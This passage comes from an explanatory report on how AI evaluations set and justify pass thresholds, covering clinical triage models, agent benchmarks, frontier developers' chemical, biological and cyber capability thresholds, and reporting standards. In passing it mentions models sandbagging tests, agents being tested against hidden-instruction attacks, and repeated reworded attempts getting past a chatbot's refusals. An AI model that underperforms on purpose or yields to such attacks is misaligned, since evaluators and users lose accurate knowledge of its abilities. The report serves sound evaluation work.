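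A correction for multiple tests is necessary when passing any one of them is enough. Suppose the company tests its software for eight different skin conditions and will sell it for any condition where it passes. If the software's true performance is exactly at the threshold for all eight and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so the company would use confidence intervals of about 99.4%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with the allowed rate divided by eight, the second with the rate divided by seven, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

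A weighted score lets strong results make up for weak ones. If the practices required only that sensitivity and specificity average at least 85%, a model with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 98% would pass despite missing 56 of the 200 melanomas. The weights also need justification. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) combines resistance to attacks, privacy and calibration into a security score, but takes the weights and thresholds as given instead of validating them.

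Many evaluators combine an overall score with minimum requirements. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language model scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. An agent passed a task if its weighted score was at least 85% and no part scored below 3. *AgentStripes* also calculates a weighted score, from ratings of 40 capabilities, but an agent can't rise above certain levels until it meets minimum requirements for documentation and other basics, for safety, and for demonstrating its safeguards in actual runs.

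These two rules look alike but had very different effects. In *EVERYDAY BENCH*, removing the minimum of 3 would have changed the results of only five of 1,463 runs, so the weighted score decided almost every result. In *AgentStripes*, the safety minimum alone held back 20 of the 30 agents, while randomly varying the weights and other scoring settings changed the final level of at most one agent. A tester who varied only the weights would conclude that the levels were very stable, although they depend heavily on the minimums.

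### Eight thresholds and their origins

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the pass, fail or inconclusive rule to medical prediction models. Its free software package checks eight criteria, two for each of four dimensions, and a model must pass on all four. A fifth dimension, Equity, is only diagnostic. In the package, "Sensitivity" means how much decisions change when the cut-off moves, not the share of melanomas found.

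| Dimension | Default thresholds | Stated origin of the first threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Altered inputs change fewer than 5% of decisions on average; correlation between patients' rankings before and after is above 0.95 | A common tolerance for decision errors when researchers validate clinical models |
| Inclusivity | AUROC differs by at most 0.05 between the best and worst patient groups; expected calibration error is at most 0.10 in every group | The "spirit" of FDA expectations, and defaults in fairness software |
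| Sensitivity | Moving the cut-off anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 changes at most 10% of decisions; at most 15% of patients score within 0.05 of the cut-off | A judgement that a change of more than 10% is substantial |
| Deployability | Scoring all the patients takes at most 500 milliseconds; for at least 80% of patients, the most influential feature is one of the model's top three overall | The refresh speed of interactive tools |
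| Equity | Correlation between predicted risk and clinical need is at least 0.70; each group's average prediction is within 0.10 of its average need | The usual label of "strong" for such a correlation |

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe these numbers as starting values informed by the literature but not derived from it, and tell users to recalibrate them for each use.

The origins of these numbers are too weak to justify them for a particular use. The 5% tolerance came from decision errors, but the criterion counts changed decisions, regardless of which patients they affect. On the triage test set, 5% of decisions is 500 lesions. A model could fail to flag any of the 180 melanomas it had found in sharp photographs and still meet the limit.

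The limit on the AUROC gap has a different problem, because the measured gap between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size. If ten groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02, the measured gap would average about 0.06, above the limit of 0.05. In one of the RISED data sets, the measured gap was 0.328, but two groups had only about 14 and 26 test patients, and the framework's own rule excludes groups of fewer than 30. Without those two, the gap was 0.221, still clearly above the limit.

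The triage model would fail the cut-off criterion because it flags 13.6% of lesions at its cut-off of 3% but would stop flagging most of them at a cut-off of 90%. This failure doesn't matter, since no practice would wait for a 90% risk of melanoma before referring a patient. RISED also reports the result for cut-offs from 30% to 70%, which is more realistic for some uses, but a deployer should choose the range from the cut-offs it might adopt.

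Bellibatlu and colleagues trained a model on each of seven health datasets, one of them synthetic. Of the six models trained on real data, five passed the main Reliability criterion, five failed Sensitivity and four failed Inclusivity. The remaining results on these three criteria were inconclusive. Every model was fast enough, but none passed every criterion, not even one with an AUROC of 0.964.

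On the synthetic data, the Reliability verdict depends on the threshold. The researchers added random noise to the inputs at two strengths and raised patients' ages by 5% or 6%. On average, these alterations changed 6.4% of decisions, with an interval from 5.8% to 7.0%, so the model fails at the default threshold of 5% and passes at 7.5%. The stated origin of the default gives no reason to prefer 5% to 7.5%, which makes the verdict close to arbitrary. The verdict also depends on the choice of alterations, since the model would have passed at 5% if the researchers had changed only the ages.

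On data about hospital patients with diabetes, altering the inputs changed only 0.04% of the model's decisions. The model would pass at any threshold a user might seriously propose, so the weak basis for the 5% limit doesn't matter in this case.

RISED also applies Holm's correction to the eight criteria, mainly to avoid false fails. As described above, a rule that requires every criterion to pass needs no correction against false passes. The appendix appears to state some hypotheses backwards. For example, it tests the hypothesis that altered inputs change at least 5% of decisions. It reports a p-value below 0.001, which would be strong evidence that they change fewer, but gives the verdict as a fail. Readers can rely on the intervals, which give the main verdicts without the correction.

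### Moving the threshold

A threshold sweep repeats the verdict at several thresholds using the same test results. It takes almost no extra work because nobody has to run the model again. Each threshold should be one that a reasonable person might defend. For the triage model, these come from the arguments in the previous section.

| Minimum sensitivity | Basis | Verdict (Wilson's interval, 85.1–93.4%) |
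|---|---|---|
| 70% | One missed melanoma in twenty spreads | pass |
| 80% | Match the typical doctor | pass |
| 85% | One missed melanoma in ten spreads | pass |
| 90% | One patient's objection | inconclusive |
| 92.5% | One missed melanoma in five spreads | inconclusive |
| 95% | Match the best doctor | fail |

The sweep shows which disagreements affect the verdict. People can accept the software whether they believe that one miss in twenty or one in ten leads to spread, but those who believe it is one in five can't accept it yet. The practices would therefore learn more from studying what happens to patients with missed melanomas than from arguing about interval methods.

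*AgentStripes* keeps an agent at one stripe if any of its main safety capabilities is rated below 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Lowering that minimum to 1 changes the final level of 13 of the 30 agents and raises the number with two stripes from one to 14. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they set the minimum by their own judgement and haven't checked it against actual harm. The levels also depend on the evidence shown to the judges. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the files also changed, only 11 of 22 did.

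The *EVERYDAY BENCH* results show that only some conclusions hold when the threshold changes. The table covers the 19 combinations of agent software and model in the benchmark's main ranking. The last two columns apply an invented criterion to Claude Opus 5.5, that it must complete at least half of all requests like those in the benchmark.

| Score needed to pass a task | Tasks passed, all 19 | Rank correlation with the 85% ranking | Tasks passed by Opus 5.5 (95% interval) | Verdict at 50% |
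|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.97 | 85.7% (76–92%) | pass |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.98 | 75.3% (65–84%) | pass |
| 85% | 31.7% | 1 | 54.5% (43–65%) | inconclusive |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.94 | 33.8% (24–45%) | fail |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.87 | 11.7% (6–21%) | fail |

The rankings are nearly the same at thresholds up to 90%. At 95% they are less stable, partly because so few runs pass. No other model beats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at any threshold. A buyer who wants the best of these agents can therefore use almost any of these thresholds. But a buyer who wants to know whether the best one is good enough can get every possible verdict from the same runs, depending on the threshold, and so has to decide what a score of 85% means for the person who receives the work.

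The date of scoring can also change whether a result meets the threshold. Huang and colleagues check agents' claims against live web pages, because outdated prices are of little use. When they rescored one fixed set of results, the average fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. A report on such a test should state the scoring date.

### Cut-offs borrowed from other fields

Evaluators often take a cut-off from an older field because it is familiar. A common example concerns Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two graders agree beyond chance:

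kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The Landis–Koch scale labels a kappa above 0.21 "fair", above 0.41 "moderate" and above 0.61 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, traces the scale to behavioural science, where the raters were people, and calls its use as a standard for AI judges a "category error".

A calculation with the unreliable grader described earlier supports the objection. That grader passed 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the grader's kappa against the correct grades is 0.85. If only 10% are good, kappa is 0.62, which still counts as "substantial", but the grader gives the model a score of 18.5%. With an acceptance threshold of 15%, the model would pass because of the grader's errors. The label therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader is accurate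 enough for the verdict. The label also changes with the proportion of good answers, even when the grader's error rates stay the same.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle more than two graders and missing grades. Its usual limits, 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones, come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Naik and colleagues applied the lower limit to their AI judges, and agreement on ten of the 40 capabilities fell below it. Alpha was 0.50 for whether another person could run the agent, partly because nearly all the ratings were the same, which lowers alpha. None of those ratings was below the capability's minimum, so the disagreement couldn't change a verdict. Alpha was 0.22 for whether the agent reports its failures, and the judges often disagreed about whether an agent met that minimum.

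The limit flagged both capabilities, but only the second is a serious problem for the verdict. Naik and colleagues now propose measuring agreement on the decision itself, which is a clear improvement, but they keep the limit of 0.667.

New limits can be as conventional as the ones they replace. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for results used to decide on deployment. For agreement between tests with simulated and real users, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 on another measure and admits that this is a round number set just above Krippendorff's 0.67.

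Caban's own survey shows a good way to handle a missed limit. Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and classified about 80% as using an unsuitable or incomplete measure of grader agreement, or none. Four raters (Caban and three language models) agreed on these classifications with an alpha of only 0.54, below even the limit Caban sets for exploratory work. Caban kept the limit and reported the share of such papers as a range, 61% to 84%. Caban relies mainly on a simpler finding, that 26 of the 55 papers reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The raters agreed more closely on which measure each paper had used, with an alpha of 0.83.

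An evaluator can test whether a borrowed cut-off transfers by finding out what it was meant to limit, checking whether the same error does similar harm in the new use, and working out whether a result just inside the limit could change the verdict. The Landis–Koch labels fail the last check in the grader example. The World Health Organization meeting's tuberculosis criteria would transfer better to a new tuberculosis test for the same kind of screening, because the harms would be similar.

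### Thresholds set after the results

A company that chooses its threshold after the test can always produce a pass. If a model found only 150 of the 200 melanomas, its interval would run from about 69% to 80%, and the company could announce that it had met a minimum of 65%. Less obviously, the company could keep the threshold and change something else. If the model found 180 melanomas, for example, switching from the planned exact method to Wilson's could turn an inconclusive result into a pass.

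Researchers can also change the rules in good faith. Naik and colleagues revised theirs after seeing results for the 30 agents. Under the earlier rules, no agent had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the revised rules, nine have zero, 20 have one and one has two. Most of the change comes from a new rule that gives an agent the lower end of its range when the judges couldn't assess a required capability. The new rule is sensible, since an agent shouldn't get a higher level because evidence is missing. But these 30 agents can't also serve as an independent test of the revised rules. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to use new agents for that test.

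Sometimes a threshold has to change after the model has been tested. If the practices learn after a year that one missed melanoma in five leads to spread, they should raise the minimum to 92.5%, even though the software has already passed at 85%. The report should then give both thresholds, the verdict under each, and the date and reason for the change. New evidence about harm is a good reason to change a threshold, but the model's score is not.

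### Models built to meet the threshold

Even when a threshold is fixed in advance, a developer can meet it by chance by testing many versions of a model. Suppose the company trains and tests 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 85%. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so if the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Versions tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, which lowers this figure, but the best result would still overstate that version's sensitivity. The company should choose a version using other data and use the final test set only once.

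Developers can also meet the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. A developer could pass RISED's cut-off test by changing every score above 0.5 to 0.95 and every other score to 0.05. Moving the cut-off between 0.10 and 0.90 would then change no decisions, but doctors could no longer tell a patient with a 55% risk from one with a 90% risk. Naik and colleagues give similar examples for agents, such as a step limit too high to matter, or an approval step that approves everything by default.

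To get beyond two stripes, an agent must demonstrate its safeguards in runs that meet set conditions, including at least 20 attempts to mislead it with hidden instructions that its developers haven't seen. These demonstrations should be much harder to fake than documentation, but the study ran none of the agents under those conditions, so this is untested. The lower levels remain easier to game. Of the 22 agents that met the basic requirements, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement.

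### Why a conventional line can still be useful

Even without a derivation, a conventional threshold fixed in advance is useful because it prevents a provider from choosing whichever standard its model meets. It also lets buyers compare products and reveals when a new version falls below a threshold that the old one met.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a fail as a reason to investigate before deployment, not as a final verdict. A somewhat arbitrary threshold is fine for that purpose, because a false alarm takes up only a few days of an engineer's time. The same threshold needs a much better justification if it determines which patients see a dermatologist urgently.

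A conventional threshold is defensible if the report states that it is a convention, shows that it was fixed before the test, and gives the verdict at the other thresholds that informed people would propose. If the verdict is the same at all of them, the exact number hardly matters. If the verdict changes, as it does for the triage model between 85% and 90%, the provider has to justify its choice by the consequences for patients or collect more evidence.

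## Capability thresholds in frontier model reports

The triage company wants a high score, and careless testing will usually lower it. A developer testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon has the opposite incentive, because a high score may put the model past a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Careless testing tends to produce a low score, which lets the developer release the model with fewer restrictions.

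A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the test didn't draw it out. The model may have refused to answer, run out of time or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered the model's scores on some biology tests. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

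### Ruling a capability in or out

A test result rules a capability in if a model without the capability would be very unlikely to achieve it, and rules the capability out if a model that had it would be very unlikely to do so badly. Many tests can produce only one of these kinds of result.

| Test | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about laboratory virology | Weak evidence of danger, because knowing the answers isn't enough to make a virus | Strong evidence of safety, if the model was doing its best |
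| A complete, realistic project | Strong evidence of danger | Weak evidence of safety, because the model might manage a different project or succeed with more help |

Sampling error also makes it harder for a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer considers a model safe if it would solve fewer than 20% of a large set of hacking tasks (these figures are invented). The model solves 6 of the 50 tasks in the test, or 12%. Wilson's 95% interval runs from 5.6% to 23.8%, so the developer can't rule out a true rate of 20% or more. If the model had solved only 2 tasks, the interval would end at 13.5%, and the developer could claim a rule-out. But the interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If another tester gave the same model better tools and it solved 15 of the 50, the developer could no longer make that claim.

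The developer also has to decide what to do when a test can't rule out a dangerous capability. According to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help at the level it then called ASL-3, so it released the model under the safeguards for that level. Applying the safeguards in such cases is the right default, since otherwise a developer could avoid them by running weak tests.

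### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can check a rule-out claim only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Subject | What the developer should report |
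|---|---|
| Threat | The capability and threat behind the test, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the developer set the grading criteria, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out ability |
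| Performance | Representative figures such as the mean and maximum, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have proved it wrong, whether the developer registered this in advance, predictions of near-term scores, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

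The results that would rule a capability in or out are the most useful item on the list. For example, a developer could state that a score below 30% rules a capability out, a score above 70% rules it in, and a score in between requires other evidence. If the developer registered those ranges before the test, it couldn't later decide that a score of 75% didn't show the capability.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can follow it even if its test is poor. The developer can also answer the question about registration by admitting that it registered nothing. Publishing some details, such as sample questions, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the published report.

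### From score to decision: Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. In practice, a well-resourced team could use a CB-2 model in place of a world-leading specialist.

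For each automated test, Anthropic set a "benchmark of notable capability", a score that it would consider worth noting.

| Test | Related threshold | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | CB-1 | Meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens | One pathogen |
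| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Mean above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a basic use of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

For CB-1, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and applied the matching safeguards, including automated filters and protection against model theft. One virology score was only 0.01 above its benchmark, but this made no difference because Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities.

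The model exceeded the basic benchmark on both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. This is consistent because Anthropic describes success on each test as a necessary but insufficient sign of the relevant ability. A low score could have helped to rule CB-2 out, but once a model does well on both tests, the verdict depends on human judgement.

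The conclusion drawn from the RNA results also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. The higher benchmark requires the model's mean to beat the best human participant. On the prediction part, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. An attacker who could recognise the best attempt would care more about it than about the mean. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic supplied graded reports from an older model's attempts and allowed more time and text, so the standard test had not measured the model's full capability.

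The human evidence came mainly from experts who planned attack scenarios with the model's help. They rated its uplift (the extra help it gives) from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, another gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about plans that wouldn't work, occasionally misreported the literature and presented guesses as firm figures.

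One exercise, however, suggests that the model can replace a good deal of ordinary expertise. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists weren't necessarily world-leading, so the exercise doesn't show that the model meets CB-2.

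The verdict is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't state what combination of ratings would have reversed it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the helpful-only version used in these exercises probably had worse weaknesses than the final model, which modestly lowers Anthropic's confidence. By STREAM's standard, the card reports model versions, human baselines and numbers of attempts well, but it poorly explains what would have proved the CB-2 conclusion wrong.

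### One verdict, two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's decisions about safeguards also didn't depend only on the CB-2 verdict. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold but still added safeguards that restrict access to biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. It did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, got the same verdict (CB-1 but not CB-2) without the extra restrictions.

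So Anthropic also uses a threshold somewhere between CB-1 and CB-2, and it hasn't published a definition. The caution is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the threshold consistently. For example, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test but got fewer restrictions. Anthropic's reason is that Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn its predictions into designs and did poorly on longer research tasks.

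Scores rose again with the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but the verdict did not change. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the graders' estimate that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered it. He also doubts that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance, since each model is only modestly better than the last.

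### OpenAI's thresholds compared

Thresholds for hacking ability are easier to compare across companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that developers had published by January 2026. A "zero-day" in these thresholds is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
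|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
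| Google | Provide "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | Give "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, among other conditions |

OpenAI's wording is easier to test than Anthropic's because it describes something a tester can observe. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, that is strong evidence that it has reached the High threshold. Failure is less informative, because the model might have succeeded against another network. OpenAI still has to decide what "reasonably hardened" means. Meta comes closer to a definition by describing a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication.

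Anthropic's threshold requires comparing what attackers could do with and without the model, then judging whether the difference is significant. This is harder to test than whether a model can run an attack alone, but it reflects the potential harm more directly, because a model that can't run an attack alone could still save a criminal group months of work.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when every new model scores near the top. A saturated test for a dangerous ability no longer provides evidence of safety, because it can't rule out that a model has that ability.

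This has happened with automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests, so Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on:

- its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them
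- an index that combines many benchmarks and shows how fast models are improving
- internal measures of research speed, many of them redacted from its public risk report, which showed no sustained doubling due to AI
- tests by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models

This evidence is more relevant to the question than a benchmark is, because it concerns actual research. But it is much harder for outsiders to check, and staff may be poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The index is also a problem, because its interpretation depends on which trend is used for comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored above the historical trend, which looks like acceleration, but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration.

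Outside testing provides only a partial check. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. It looked for evidence that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

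Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold is more doubtful, and Mowshowitz objects to it. He reports that, a few days before his article, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If the threshold is a twofold acceleration, the estimate is just below it, but the range extends well above it. Under the three-way rule for the triage model, that result would be inconclusive rather than a rule-out.

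Developers may also discount high scores. On a test of planning covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but simulated targets make low scores just as unreliable, so a developer that discounts a high score for this reason shouldn't accept a low one as proof of safety.

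### Vague words and yes-or-no lines

Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Using words such as "meaningful" in thresholds adds to the problem. If a model cuts the time a novice needs to build a piece of malware from ten weeks to seven, readers could disagree about whether that is meaningful, and more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement.

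Numbers reduce the vagueness but don't remove it. Anthropic reads "dramatic acceleration" as a sustained doubling due to AI, so people can at least argue about measurements. They can still disagree about how long the doubling must last and how much of the speed-up AI caused.

A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how close a model is to crossing it. A model just short of CB-2 is probably much more dangerous than one that barely meets CB-1, which is presumably why Anthropic restricts some models further. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. This change allows for degrees of risk but makes it harder to show that a verdict is wrong.

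Thresholds can also change. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that an earlier wording of CB-2 was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but substituting seems harder than assisting, so a model could meet the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to this threshold and to the one for AI research, so readers can at least see that they changed.

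### Probabilities of harm instead

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by requiring that a model add no more than a stated amount to the yearly probability of a major attack. Jackson and colleagues want cyber thresholds to be quantitative and propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Analysts take the probabilities from test results and data on real attacks, and update them as evidence arrives.

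Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A simple version with invented numbers has two events: whether a message is convincing or clumsy, and whether the recipient falls for it. Recipients fall for 20% of convincing messages and 5% of clumsy ones. Without AI, 30% of messages are convincing, so the success rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. If AI makes 90% of messages convincing, the rate rises to 18.5%. A benchmark of persuasive writing would help estimate only the share of convincing messages. The network also shows other factors that matter, such as how many messages criminals send and how many the filters stop.

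The main reply is that nobody can estimate such probabilities well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is the product of four quantities, including how many groups try and what share escape detection, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine (3 raised to the power √4). If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the true chance could then be anywhere from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 90,000, and evaluators couldn't clearly tell whether it was above or below a limit set within that range. If all four estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81.

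Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They say a usable threshold must be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Testers should debate the threshold while designing the evaluation, not after seeing the results.

That argument supports capability thresholds in general more strongly than it supports the current ones. CB-2 corresponds closely to a threat, but experts who used the same model rated its uplift anywhere from 0 to about 3, and no published rule converts such ratings into a verdict. The best approach probably depends on the harm. Phishing is common enough that developers can estimate its probability from data and base decisions directly on that estimate. For biological weapons, a rough estimate of risk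 can help a developer choose where to set the capability threshold, which the developer can then write as a list of tasks and results.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers risk acceptance and test quality. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out the company's risk tiers and how it meets the Code.

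Under the Code, a developer must explain in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The developer defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may also use other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be a level that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

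The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the developer both chooses the tiers and tests models against them. The requirement that tiers be measurable limits this choice somewhat. A tier such as CB-2 would meet that requirement more convincingly if the developer stated which expert ratings or completed tasks would count as crossing the tier. Extra safeguards for models just short of a tier provide a safety margin, but the Code's logic suggests that a developer should also explain how wide the margin is and why.

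The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test situation and not caused by a faulty method, so a low score caused by refusals wouldn't meet this requirement. External validity, which means that the result holds outside the test, would be hard to show for a test of influence campaigns on simulated people. The Code also requires elicitation good enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve. A developer that expects attackers to make hundreds of attempts with specialised tools can't rule out a capability by giving the model one attempt without those tools.

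## Reporting results to deployers

A frontier developer runs its own tests and decides what to do about the results, but the practices have to rely on the triage company's account. A "pass" gives them only part of the information they need to decide whether to use the software, for which patients, with what checks by staff, and when to stop.

| Decision | What the practices need from the report |
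|---|---|
| Whether to use it | Each acceptance criterion with its verdict, how well their doctors do now, and who ran the test |
| For which patients | Intended and excluded uses, results for each group of patients, and conditions that make the software worse |
| With what checks | Which errors to expect, what happens to unflagged patients, and whether staff can spot a wrong result |
| When to stop | The version tested, the share of patients it normally flags, and the events that call for a new test |

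A long report can still leave these decisions open. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample about a mock model that predicts loan defaults, arranged by eleven ethical principles. A box near the front reads "tests successfully run: 3 / 3". This means only that the software finished the tests, though a hurried manager could read it as three passes. Eight pages later, the report shows that accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the toolkit altered the data. On that page, the drop is described as large, but there is no stated limit and no discussion of whether a lender could use a model that was right half the time to begin with.

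### Recent guidance and formats

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to state what kind of use their results apply to, including whether a user gets one attempt or hundreds. If a chatbot refuses 99% of forbidden requests, a user has a 1% chance of getting an answer in one attempt, but about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer in 200 reworded attempts, if the attempts are independent. The department also wants confidence intervals in almost every report, and more disclosure for systems that could do more harm. This advice is sensible, though the department doesn't support it with a survey of existing reports.

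NIST's draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, dates from January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft in July, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a different draft.

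AI 800-2 matters most to deployers for its practice of reporting qualified claims, which state their own conditions. "The software detects 90% of melanomas" is unqualified. A qualified version would be "Version 1.0, at a cut-off of 3%, flagged 180 of 200 melanomas in photographs taken by general practice staff". A practice that uses a different cut-off can see from the qualified version that the result doesn't apply to it.

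In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University want each claim to reflect whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that handles 90% of refund requests correctly could be a good assistant to a clerk, but if it handled 1,000 requests a day alone, it would get 100 wrong. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the practice is written for technical readers, although insurers already use evaluation results to price cover for AI operators. It also says the draft gives no guidance on when to repeat a test. The Box Commons has a stake in this because it campaigns for independent credentials for AI agents, but both gaps matter to deployers.

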